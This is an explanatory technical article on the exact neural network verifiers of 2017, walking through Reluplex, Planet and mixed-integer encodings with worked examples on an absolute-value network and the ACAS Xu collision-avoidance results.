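# The exact neural network verifiers of 2017: Reluplex, Planet, DLV and the first mixed-integer encodings

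## What an exact verifier has to decide

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input from some set, or else to find an input on which it fails. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that uses logic and mathematics to give guarantees about software. Testing can miss a failure because it checks only finitely many inputs, and the set is usually infinite for a neural network, whose inputs are real numbers. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how the aviation industry came to use formal proofs in certifying conventional software. Proofs about neural networks are more recent. Between October 2016 and June 2017, five research groups released verification methods that aimed at exact answers, and four of the groups concentrated on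 ReLU networks, a common and comparatively tractable kind.

### ReLU networks and phases

A feed-forward neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, s), which leaves a positive sum s unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) writes the values of layer i as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where the matrix W_i holds the weights and the vector B_i the biases. Training determines the weights and biases, which are constants by the time verification starts.

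The graph of the ReLU has two straight pieces, and a node's phase is the piece it is using. The node is active when its output equals its sum, and inactive when its output is 0. The pieces meet at a sum of exactly 0, where *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) allows the node to be in either phase. As long as no node changes phase, the whole network is a linear function of its input.

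The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two hidden nodes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and one output y = a + b with no activation function. It computes the absolute value of x. For x = 0.7, the hidden values are 0.7 and 0, so y = 0.7. For x = −0.7, they are 0 and 0.7, so y is again 0.7.

### Properties and violations

Nobody can define mathematically what makes an image a picture of a cat, so nobody can prove that a network recognises cats correctly. Albarghouthi (2021) concludes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that verification has to work with partial requirements, called properties. A property has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Katz and colleagues tested their method on the ACAS Xu networks, 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice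 and recommends the one with the lowest score. In one property of these networks, the precondition is that the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower. The postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1,500.

A verifier negates the postcondition and checks whether any input, together with the network's output for it, satisfies both this negation and the precondition. If such an input exists, the answer is SAT (for "satisfiable"), and the verifier returns the input as a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT, which proves the property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still treat each specification as the description of a counterexample. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*,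 frame the same problem as whether the network can reach any output in a set O from an input in a set I, where linear constraints must describe both sets. This requirement is less restrictive than it may seem, because Ehlers points out that extra nodes in the network can express more complicated combinations of linear conditions.

Suppose the absolute-value network has the precondition −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the postcondition y < 1.5. No x in that range violates the postcondition by giving y ≥ 1.5, so the correct answer is UNSAT. With the postcondition y < 0.5, the correct answer is SAT, and x = 0.8 is a counterexample.

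In image recognition the usual property is local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. Suppose the absolute-value network labels an input "large" when y ≥ 0.5 and "small" otherwise. At x = 0.8 it is locally robust for δ = 0.2, since every input from 0.6 to 1 is "large". It is not locally robust there for δ = 0.4, because the range then includes the input 0.4, which is "small". Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define safety in much the same way: a single classification decision is safe if the class stays the same throughout a region around the image.

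Local robustness is attractive because it doesn't require a formal definition of a class such as "cat". It requires only an image with a known label and the assumption, supplied by the user, that the correct label is the same throughout the neighbourhood. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligible distance makes the result uninformative, while at a large enough distance a different label may be correct. A proof of local robustness also covers only one neighbourhood, so each image needs its own proof.

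### Soundness, completeness and interval bounds

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete, or exact, if it always produces a proof or a true counterexample given enough time. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on every formal method, although it may hold only for an idealised version of the program, such as one that uses exact real numbers. No tool can decide for every possible program whether it is correct, so a tool's designers must give up full automation, generality or completeness. An exact verifier for ReLU networks gives up generality. A feed-forward network has no loops and only finitely many combinations of phases, so a procedure that checks them all must eventually finish.

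An exact verifier may take a long time to finish, so in practice every verifier runs with a time limit. The field treats a wrong answer as much worse than a timeout. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct answer, whether the property held or was violated, 0 for a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest method that is sound but incomplete. It replaces each value in the network with a range and computes the ranges layer by layer. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) gives the rule for a weighted sum. Each weight is multiplied by both ends of its input's range. The lower bound is the sum of the smaller products, and the upper bound is the sum of the larger ones. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with 0.

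In the absolute-value network with x in [−1, 1], the sums at the two hidden nodes are x and −x, which both lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLU, each node has the range [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives their total the range [0, 2]. The true maximum is 1. An output of 2 would require both a = 1 and b = 1, hence both x = 1 and x = −1. Interval arithmetic cannot exclude this because it keeps a separate range for each node and drops the relation between the nodes. Albarghouthi shows the same loss in a simpler case, where x is in [0, 1] and interval arithmetic gives x + (−x) the range [−1, 1], although it is always 0. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) contains a theorem that connects such imprecision with non-invertibility, and the absolute value is not invertible, since it sends 1 and −1 to the same output.

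Interval bounds therefore prove y < 2.5 but not y < 1.5, though both are true. A case split on the phase of a single node, a, is enough to prove the second. If a is active, x lies in [0, 1], so −x lies in [−1, 0], b is 0, and y lies in [0, 1]. If a is inactive, x lies in [−1, 0], so a is 0, b lies in [0, 1], and y again lies in [0, 1]. Neither case allows y ≥ 1.5, so the property holds.

### From phases to linear programs

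A larger network may need many such splits before the remaining question is easy. If splitting continues until every node has a fixed phase, only linear constraints remain, as Ehlers shows. An active node's sum must be at least 0, and its output must equal that sum. An inactive node's sum must be at most 0, and its output must be 0. Together with the linear constraints of the property, these constraints form a linear program.

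A linear program (LP) is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, sometimes with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. An LP solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, or establishes that there are none. The classic method is the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig developed in 1947. In the version that Albarghouthi presents, the algorithm starts with every variable at 0, picks a bound that the current values violate, changes another variable to repair it, and repeats. The repair may violate a different bound, which must then be repaired too. If a violated bound cannot be repaired, the constraints contradict one another. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, and Ehlers notes that the simplex algorithm is often faster in practice than the polynomial-time algorithms, despite its exponential worst case. An LP solver cannot handle a choice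 between constraints, because all its constraints must hold together. A ReLU node introduces such a choice because it is either active or inactive.

The absolute-value network has two hidden nodes and hence four combinations of phases:

| Node a | Node b | Condition on x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | x |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 | −x |
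| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 |

Each row is one linear program. With the constraints −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5 added, all four are infeasible. This proves y < 1.5 again, but takes more work than the first proof.

A network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive nodes. An ACAS Xu network is small, but its 300 ReLU nodes give up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Katz and colleagues observed that solvers run into this growth in practice too, which limits plain enumeration to very small networks. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

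However, a verifier need not check most of the combinations. Two of the four rows above describe only the point x = 0. Bounds can rule out others before the search begins. As Cheng and colleagues note, a node's phase is fixed if the range of its sum lies entirely on one side of 0. For x in [0.2, 1], interval arithmetic fixes the phases of both nodes in the example, so there are no cases left to split.

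### Solvers that search through cases

Three kinds of general-purpose solver already existed for problems that mix constraints with choices, and the methods of 2016 and 2017 borrow from them or compete with them.

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true/false variables and looks for values that make it true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each an "or" of variables or negated variables, and all the clauses must hold. Take the clauses "p or r", "not p or q" and "not q or not r", an example from Albarghouthi. If the solver tries p = true, the second clause forces q to be true, the third then forces r to be false, and the formula is satisfied. Deriving forced values this way is called unit propagation. When a choice leads to a contradiction, the solver backtracks. Modern solvers also add a clause ruling out the combination of values that caused the contradiction, so that the search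 does not repeat it. True/false variables suit the phases of ReLU nodes but not the weights, because a SAT solver has no arithmetic over the real numbers.

A SAT solver can't do arithmetic, so an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines it with a procedure for linear constraints, such as the simplex algorithm. The SAT solver first treats each inequality as a true/false variable. Albarghouthi gives the example "x ≥ 10, and either x < 0 or y ≥ 0". The SAT solver may start by setting both x ≥ 10 and x < 0 to true. The arithmetic procedure finds that these contradict each other and a clause is added to forbid the pair. The SAT solver then tries x ≥ 10 with y ≥ 0, which works. A ReLU node is encoded in such a formula as an "or" between the constraints for its active phase and those for its inactive phase. Ehlers reports that the resulting problems are very hard for SMT solvers,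 which have to try many combinations of phases before they reach an answer.

A MILP solver handles mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 and 1 can represent the phase of a node. The big-M encoding ties this variable to the node through linear constraints containing a constant M, chosen large enough to bound the node's values. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, so the phase variable can take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear relaxation, a set of linear constraints that every true behaviour of the network satisfies, but so do some impossible ones. If the relaxation has no solution, the solver can discard the case. If it finds a solution where a phase variable is a fraction, such as 0.4, it splits the problem into one case where the variable is 0 and another where it is 1,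 then continues with each. This procedure is called branch and bound.

Albarghouthi notes that SMT over linear real arithmetic and MILP are equivalent problems, so for a ReLU network the choice between them changes only how the verifier searches for an answer. Search is still the central problem. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a fast method of propagating linear bounds through the network.

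DLV, by Huang and colleagues at the University of Oxford, appeared on arXiv in October 2016. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues at Stanford University, followed in February 2017. Planet, by Ehlers at the University of Bremen, and the mixed-integer encoding by Cheng and colleagues at the Munich institute fortiss both appeared in May 2017. Lomuscio and Maganti at Imperial College London followed with their encoding in June. The methods differ in how they search the phases of a network, or in what they search instead.

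## Reluplex: extend the simplex method and split cases only when forced

An SMT solver that treats every ReLU as an "or" between two phases has to choose a phase for one node after another. Katz and colleagues report that earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. In 2016, Bastani and colleagues avoided the choice by considering only neighbourhoods so small that no node changes phase. This leaves a single linear program, but it checks only an approximation of the property.

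Reluplex, whose name joins "ReLU" and "simplex", keeps the whole input region. It postpones case splits because many ReLUs never need one. The solver looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, temporarily allowing a node's output to differ from the ReLU of its weighted input sum. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits on a node's phase only when repeated corrections of that node have failed.

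### Simplex: tableau, pivot and update

The simplex method first looks for any solution to the constraints and then for the best one, but Reluplex needs only the first stage. It stores a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value for each variable, along with a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic.

Suppose the constraints are x + z ≥ 1, x = 0 and 0 ≤ z ≤ 3. The solver introduces a new basic variable s with the equation s = x + z and the lower bound 1. All variables start at 0, which satisfies the equation but leaves s below its bound.

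Two operations change this state:

- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it, which keeps every equation true.
- A pivot makes a basic variable non-basic and a non-basic one basic. The solver rearranges one equation and substitutes the result into the others. No values change, and the equations keep the same solutions.

The solver cannot update s directly, because the equation determines its value. It must pivot s with a variable that has slack, meaning room to move within its bounds in the direction that helps. The variable x has no slack because it must stay at 0, but z can rise. The pivot gives z = s − x. Now s is non-basic, and an update sets it to 1, which raises z to 1. All bounds now hold, so the solver has found a solution. If z had also been limited to 0, no variable would have had slack, and the solver would have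 returned UNSAT because the constraints contradict one another.

### Two variables for every node

Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU node by two variables. The backward-facing variable holds the node's sum and appears in the equation linking the node to the previous layer. The forward-facing variable holds the node's output and appears in the equations for the next layer. The simplex part of the solver treats the two as separate, so a pair can be broken, meaning that the forward value differs from max(0, backward value).

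Five rules deal with these pairs. In their names, b stands for "backward" and f for "forward".

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | The pair is broken, the backward variable is non-basic and the forward value is at least 0 | Gives the backward variable the forward value |
| Update_f | The pair is broken and the forward variable is non-basic | Sets the forward variable to max(0, backward value) |
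| PivotForRelu | A variable in a pair is basic | Pivots it with a non-basic variable, so that an update becomes possible |
| ReluSplit | The bounds of the backward variable allow both signs | Creates an inactive case, with upper bound 0, and an active case, with lower bound 0 |
| ReluSuccess | All variables are within their bounds and no pair is broken | Answers SAT |

Reluplex keeps the simplex rules for pivoting, updating and detecting a contradiction. ReluSuccess replaces the simplex rule that returns a solution as soon as all the bounds hold.

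In SMT terms, Reluplex is a theory solver, the component that handles arithmetic. Its theory is linear arithmetic over the real numbers with one additional kind of constraint, ReLU(x, y), which is true exactly when y = max(0, x). A network becomes a list of constraints that must all hold, with no "or" for the SAT solver to handle. The SAT solver has to choose between cases only when the theory solver requests a split. This arrangement, called splitting on demand, predates Reluplex.

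### A search that needs no split

The paper's worked example uses the absolute-value network from the previous section, with input x, hidden nodes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and output y = a + b. The question is whether an input in [0, 1] can give an output in [0.5, 1]. The weights in the paper's equations make the output |x|, although Katz and colleagues state that it always equals x. This doesn't affect the example, because |x| = x for every input in [0, 1].

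Write a_in and a_out for the backward and forward variables of node a, and b_in and b_out for those of node b. Three extra basic variables encode the network:

- e1 = −x + a_in
- e2 = x + b_in
- e3 = −a_out − b_out + y

Each auxiliary variable has both bounds set to 0, which forces a_in = x, b_in = −x and y = a_out + b_out. The forward variables must be at least 0, and the backward variables have no bounds. The strategy is to repair violated bounds first, then broken pairs.

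| Step | x | a_in | a_out | b_in | b_out | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e3 is 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot e3 with a_out, update e3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Pair a is broken |
| 3. Update_b sets a_in to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e1 is 0.5 |
| 4. Pivot e1 with x, update e1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | e2 is 0.5 |
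| 5. Pivot e2 with b_in, update e2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

After step 2 an ordinary simplex solver would stop, because every variable is within its bounds. Reluplex continues because node a has a sum of 0 but an output of 0.5, which violates the ReLU. Step 3 repairs the pair but disturbs an equation, and steps 4 and 5 pass the change back to the input and on to node b. At the end b_in is −0.5 and b_out is 0, as a ReLU requires. Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5 without having to choose a phase.

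### Why repairs are not enough

In step 2, b_out also had slack, so e3 could have been pivoted with b_out instead. This would have set b_out to 0.5 while b_in was still 0. Update_b would then raise b_in to 0.5, which would also raise e2 to 0.5. Because the input x is already at its lower bound, only b_in can bring e2 back to 0, and pivoting the two returns b_in to 0. The pair is then broken as before, but neither update applies because both its variables are basic.

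If PivotForRelu pivots b_out with a_out, Update_f can set b_out to 0. That raises a_out to 0.5, and the search reaches the same solution as before. But PivotForRelu can also pivot b_in with e2, after which the failed repair starts again. The repair rules allow the solver to repeat this loop forever.

The solver therefore counts the repairs and pivots it performs on each pair and applies ReluSplit when the count reaches 5, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. This rule is meant to confine splits to the pairs that keep needing repair. In the example, a split on node b ends the loop. The active case requires b_in ≥ 0, which leaves only x = 0, where the output is 0 and therefore too small. The inactive case contains the solution.

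Repairs can find a counterexample but cannot prove that none exists. Pivots and updates leave the set of solutions unchanged, so the solver can answer UNSAT only when the equations and bounds contradict each other in every case it has created by splitting. Repairs contribute to that proof indirectly, by determining which nodes the solver splits on and which equations it can use to derive bounds.

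### Tighter bounds and fewer cases

Bound tightening computes a new range for a basic variable by applying interval arithmetic to its equation in the tableau. Pivoting rearranges these equations, so bounds on the output can tighten bounds on the input, as well as the other way round.

The paper's example omits bound tightening, which would have determined the phase of both nodes. Since b_in = −x + e2, where x is in [0, 1] and e2 is 0, b_in lies in [−1, 0] and node b can only output 0. The output equation then gives a_out = y, so a_out is at least 0.5. Node a must therefore be active, and x must be at least 0.5.

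Ordinary simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because the calculation takes time. The extra time is worthwhile in Reluplex because tighter bounds can fix a ReLU's phase, and the solver then doesn't need to split on it. The program tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and those of the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues often observed that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, or about 30 in a network of 300, fixed all the others.

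Tightening can also reveal a contradiction, when a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound. The solver then has to undo a split, and it uses conflict analysis to work out how far back it can go. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that already follows from the first five. Trying the other cases of the sixth, seventh and eighth splits would be useless, so the solver jumps back past all three. SAT solvers had used this technique, known as back-jumping, since the 1990s.

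Another shortcut, under-approximation, ignores a small part of the search space. If the lower bound on a node's sum is slightly below 0, the solver can raise the bound to 0 and treat the node as active. Any counterexample it then finds is genuine, because it also satisfies the original constraints. If the narrowed problem is UNSAT, the original may still have a counterexample in the part that the solver ignored.

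Katz and colleagues report no runs with any one of these techniques switched off. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from lazy repair, the central idea of Reluplex, and how much from bound tightening, which could also help a solver that splits eagerly. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) later treated Reluplex as a special case of branch and bound. It compares verifiers by how they compute bounds, what they can split on and how they choose the next split. In these terms, Reluplex's count of failed repairs is a rule for choosing the next split.

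### Completeness, and a correction in the journal version

With exact arithmetic, Reluplex answers UNSAT only when no counterexample exists. If a counterexample exists, pivots and updates do not remove it, derived bounds exclude only impossible values, and each split leaves it in at least one of the two cases. The solver therefore cannot reach a contradiction in every case, which it must do to answer UNSAT. The program itself used floating-point numbers, with safeguards that limited rounding errors but did not guarantee soundness.

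To prove completeness, Katz and colleagues describe a simple strategy that always finishes, in which the solver splits on every ReLU and then runs simplex on each case with a pivot rule that prevents cycling. The lazy strategy also finishes, because there are finitely many ReLUs and each can be repaired only a fixed number of times before the solver splits on it.

The 2017 completeness proof has a gap. It assumes that once every ReLU node is fixed as active or inactive, any solution of the linear constraints also satisfies the ReLUs. But the ReluSplit rule, as printed, changes only one bound of the backward variable, which holds the node's input sum. In the active case, this allows an input sum of 1 with an output of 2, which satisfies the bounds but not the ReLU. This flaw is in the written rule and may not have been in the program.

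Katz and colleagues repaired the rule in a longer version of the paper, subtitled "a calculus for reasoning about deep neural networks", which appeared in *Formal Methods in System Design* in February 2022. The active case now adds an equation that makes the forward variable equal to the backward one, and the inactive case now also fixes the forward variable at 0. Under a new rule, the solver returns UNSAT when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. The journal version also restricts the claim about the example network to non-negative inputs, specifies that the output layer applies no ReLU, and corrects a detail of the NP-completeness proof. Its account of the aircraft study is essentially the same.

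### Forty-five networks in place of a table

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. At the time of the Reluplex work, a successor called ACAS X was under development, with a variant, ACAS Xu, that advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal manoeuvres. The developers of ACAS Xu had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and they were concerned that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory for it.

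A neural network that approximates the table needs far less space. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who also co-wrote the Reluplex paper, explored this replacement with colleagues in 2016. A single network came first, and an array of 45 smaller ones then made lookups faster. The 45 networks together occupy less than 3 MB. Because a network is continuous, it can sometimes outperform the table, which covers only discrete points.

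The full system has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the speed of the aircraft itself
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advice

The last two inputs take only set values, nine for the time and five for the previous advice. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network, which leaves five inputs per network. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, a strong one by 3 degrees. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers.

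Replacing the table with a continuous neural network created a problem for certification. Earlier work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation could not rule out a fault between the tested points.

### Ten properties and what Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to check that the networks give no unnecessary turning advice, that regions with the same correct advice contain no stray alerts, and that strong turns do not appear when a loss of vertical separation is far off. The table below gives the total time and total number of splits across all networks with the stated result.

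| Property | Requirement | Result | Time (seconds) | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 394,517 for the 41 proofs | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Violated on 35, proved on 1 | 82,419 and 463 | 284,515 and 88,388 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 28,156 | 52,080 |
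| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 19,355 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated on 1 | 40,102 | 116,697 |
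| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 19,944 | 88,520 |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours in total, or 2.7 hours per network. They averaged about 37,000 splits each, far fewer than the 2^300 combinations of phases. Property 4 took about five minutes per network, while the single proof of property 6 took 50 hours.

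The size of the input region explains some of this variation. Properties 3 and 4 cover intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead. Property 7, which timed out, allows any distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and heading, and a wide range of speeds. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout to the large region and the particular network. Size doesn't explain all of the variation, though, because property 9 covers a much narrower set of encounters than property 10 but took five times as long.

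The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 for property 4 to 69 for the single network of property 8. Each network has 300 nodes, so Katz's group took these low depths as evidence that the solver left many nodes unsplit. However, the maximum depth only limits how many nodes were split along any one branch, and different branches may split on different nodes. The depths still show that the solver could close a branch long before it had chosen a phase for every node.

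Two properties turned out to be false, for different reasons. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable, which means the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may continue to favour turning even when the intruder is far away.

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found an input, with a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, where the network gave neither permitted answer and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

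Some of these properties required more than one run of the solver. To violate property 5, for example, an input must give at least one of the four other outputs a lower score than "strong right". A plain list of constraints cannot express this "at least one" condition. As Bunel and colleagues note, the Stanford group split such properties into separate queries.

The same program also solved eight simpler test queries on which general-purpose solvers mostly timed out.

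### Local and global robustness

The aircraft networks also served for tests of local robustness, with the recommended advice as the label. Katz and colleagues took one network, five arbitrary inputs and five values of the distance δ:

| Input | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | Violated, 135 s | Violated, 239 s | Violated, 24 s | Proved, 609 s | Proved, 57 s |
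| Point 2 | Proved, 5,880 s | Proved, 1,167 s | Proved, 285 s | Proved, 57 s | Proved, 5 s |
| Point 3 | Proved, 863 s | Proved, 436 s | Proved, 99 s | Proved, 53 s | Proved, 1 s |
| Point 4 | Violated, 2 s | Violated, 977 s | Violated, 1,168 s | Proved, 656 s | Proved, 7 s |
| Point 5 | Proved, 14,560 s | Proved, 4,344 s | Proved, 1,331 s | Proved, 221 s | Proved, 6 s |

Reluplex answered all 25 queries, with 19 proofs and 6 counterexamples. At every point, proofs took longer for larger δ. At point 5, the time rose from 6 seconds to about four hours. A larger neighbourhood leaves more nodes with an undecided phase, which probably accounts for much of the increase. The times for counterexamples follow no such pattern, since a search can stop at the first one it finds. At point 4, Reluplex found a counterexample in 2 seconds at δ = 0.1 but took 1,168 seconds to find one at δ = 0.05.

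The answers also bound the largest safe δ, which lies between 0.025 and 0.05 for points 1 and 4 and is at least 0.1 for the other three. Repeatedly halving the interval for points 1 and 4 would narrow it. Five arbitrary points in one network cannot show how common such robustness is. Katz and colleagues expected that users would have to set an acceptable δ separately for each input.

They also defined global robustness, which applies to all inputs at once. The solver receives two copies of the network, with inputs x1 and x2, and the constraint that x1 and x2 differ by at most δ in each coordinate. It then searches for a pair of inputs that makes some output differ by more than ε between the copies. If no such pair exists, the network is ε-globally-robust for that δ. The absolute-value network has this property with ε = δ, because its output never changes by more than its input does.

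The definition compares scores rather than labels because a global requirement that nearby inputs receive the same label would be too strict. Almost any useful classifier would violate it, since inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

Global robustness is much harder to prove than local robustness. The proof involves two copies of the network, which for ACAS Xu contain 600 ReLUs in total, and the inputs are not limited to a small neighbourhood, so bounds fix fewer phases in advance. Katz and colleagues proved global robustness only for small networks.

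## Planet: search the phases with a SAT solver, guided by a linear relaxation

Planet chooses phases from the start, whereas Reluplex puts off choosing them for as long as it can. Rüdiger Ehlers developed Planet at the University of Bremen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He used a SAT solver to choose the phases because each choice is a true/false decision and SAT solvers learn from failed combinations of choices.

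Ordinary SMT solvers already combine a SAT solver with a procedure for linear constraints, but they do badly on neural networks because they leave out the constraints for nodes that have no phase yet. In the earlier absolute-value network, x is in [−1, 1], a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and y = a + b. Suppose that a violation requires y ≥ 1.2. Once the SAT solver has made node a active, the linear program contains a = x and x ≥ 0, but nothing linking b to x, because b's phase is still undecided. The linear program therefore allows b = 1.2, and the solver cannot rule out the violation until it has chosen a phase for b as well. In a network with hundreds of nodes, a contradiction may appear only after the solver has fixed most of the phases.

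Ehlers therefore adds linear constraints for every node before the search begins. They hold whichever phase the SAT solver later chooses, and together they roughly approximate the whole network. Each choice of a phase then makes the approximation more precise at one node. General MILP solvers also use a relaxation of the whole problem, but they typically search by branch and bound, without SAT-style reasoning.

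The approach is worthwhile only if most combinations of phases are impossible and the linear constraints can rule them out early. Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems Part III*, a set of summer-school lectures, plotted how many combinations actually occur in small networks with two ReLU layers. The chart shows at most a few thousand for layers of up to 15 nodes, although two layers of 15 nodes have 2^30 (about a billion) conceivable combinations.

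### The triangle around a ReLU

Let c be a node's weighted sum and d its output, and suppose that c is known to lie between l and u. If both bounds lie on the same side of 0, the phase is fixed and no approximation is needed. When l is negative and u is positive, Planet uses three constraints:

- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ c
- d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The first two follow from the definition, since max(0, c) is never smaller than 0 or c. The third comes from the straight line joining the two ends of the graph, where the output is 0 at c = l and u at c = u. This line has slope u/(u − l), which gives the expression on the right. The graph of the ReLU bends upwards, so it never rises above the segment joining two of its points.

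The constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Bunel and colleagues describe it as the convex hull of the ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Any tighter linear constraints on c and d alone would exclude points on the graph. The triangle is now usually called the triangle relaxation, and verivital's later verifier *nnenum* also uses the word "triangle" for it.

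In the absolute-value network both sums range over [−1, 1], so l = −1 and u = 1. The third constraint becomes a ≤ (x + 1)/2 for the first node and b ≤ (−x + 1)/2 for the second. Adding the two gives

y = a + b ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

This is the true maximum, whereas interval arithmetic gave 2. Adding the constraint y ≥ 1.2 makes the linear program infeasible, which rules out the violation without any splits. The bound is tighter because both constraints keep x. When one node's upper limit rises with x, the other's falls by the same amount, and separate intervals don't capture this relation.

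Bunel and colleagues compare these constraints with the relaxation implicit in Reluplex, which keeps the first two constraints but replaces the third with d ≤ u. In the example, this allows a = 1 and b = 1 together, so y can still reach 2. The line in Planet's third constraint never rises above u within the node's range, so Planet's relaxation is always at least as tight.

The linear program is still a relaxation. At x = 0 both true outputs are 0, but the triangles allow each to be as large as 0.5, and y can take any value from 0 to 1. An infeasible linear program therefore proves that no violation exists, but if the program is feasible, a violation may or may not exist.

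The size of the gap depends on the bounds. The triangle has area −lu/2, which is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 0.125 for [−0.5, 0.5]. Halving both bounds removes three quarters of the area, and Planet does considerable work to tighten the bounds before it searches.

### Max-pooling nodes

Urban and Miné report that Planet accepts fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it adds only linear equations. Max-pooling nodes, which many image networks contain, need their own relaxation. Each outputs the largest of its inputs, typically the values in a small patch of the image. It has one phase for each input that could be the largest, so a two-by-two patch gives four phases.

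For inputs c_1 to c_k with lower bounds l_1 to l_k, the constraints on the output d are:

- d ≥ c_i for every input i
- d ≤ (c_1 + … + c_k) − (l_1 + … + l_k) + max(l_1, …, l_k)

To derive the second, suppose that input j is the largest, so that d = c_j. Then d equals the sum of all the inputs minus the inputs other than j. Each of those others is at least as large as its lower bound, so d is at most the sum of all the inputs minus the lower bounds of the others. Any input could be the largest, so the verifier uses the weakest of these limits, which leaves the highest lower bound out of the subtraction. With two inputs whose lower bounds are 0.2 and 0.5, the result is d ≤ c_1 + c_2 − 0.2.

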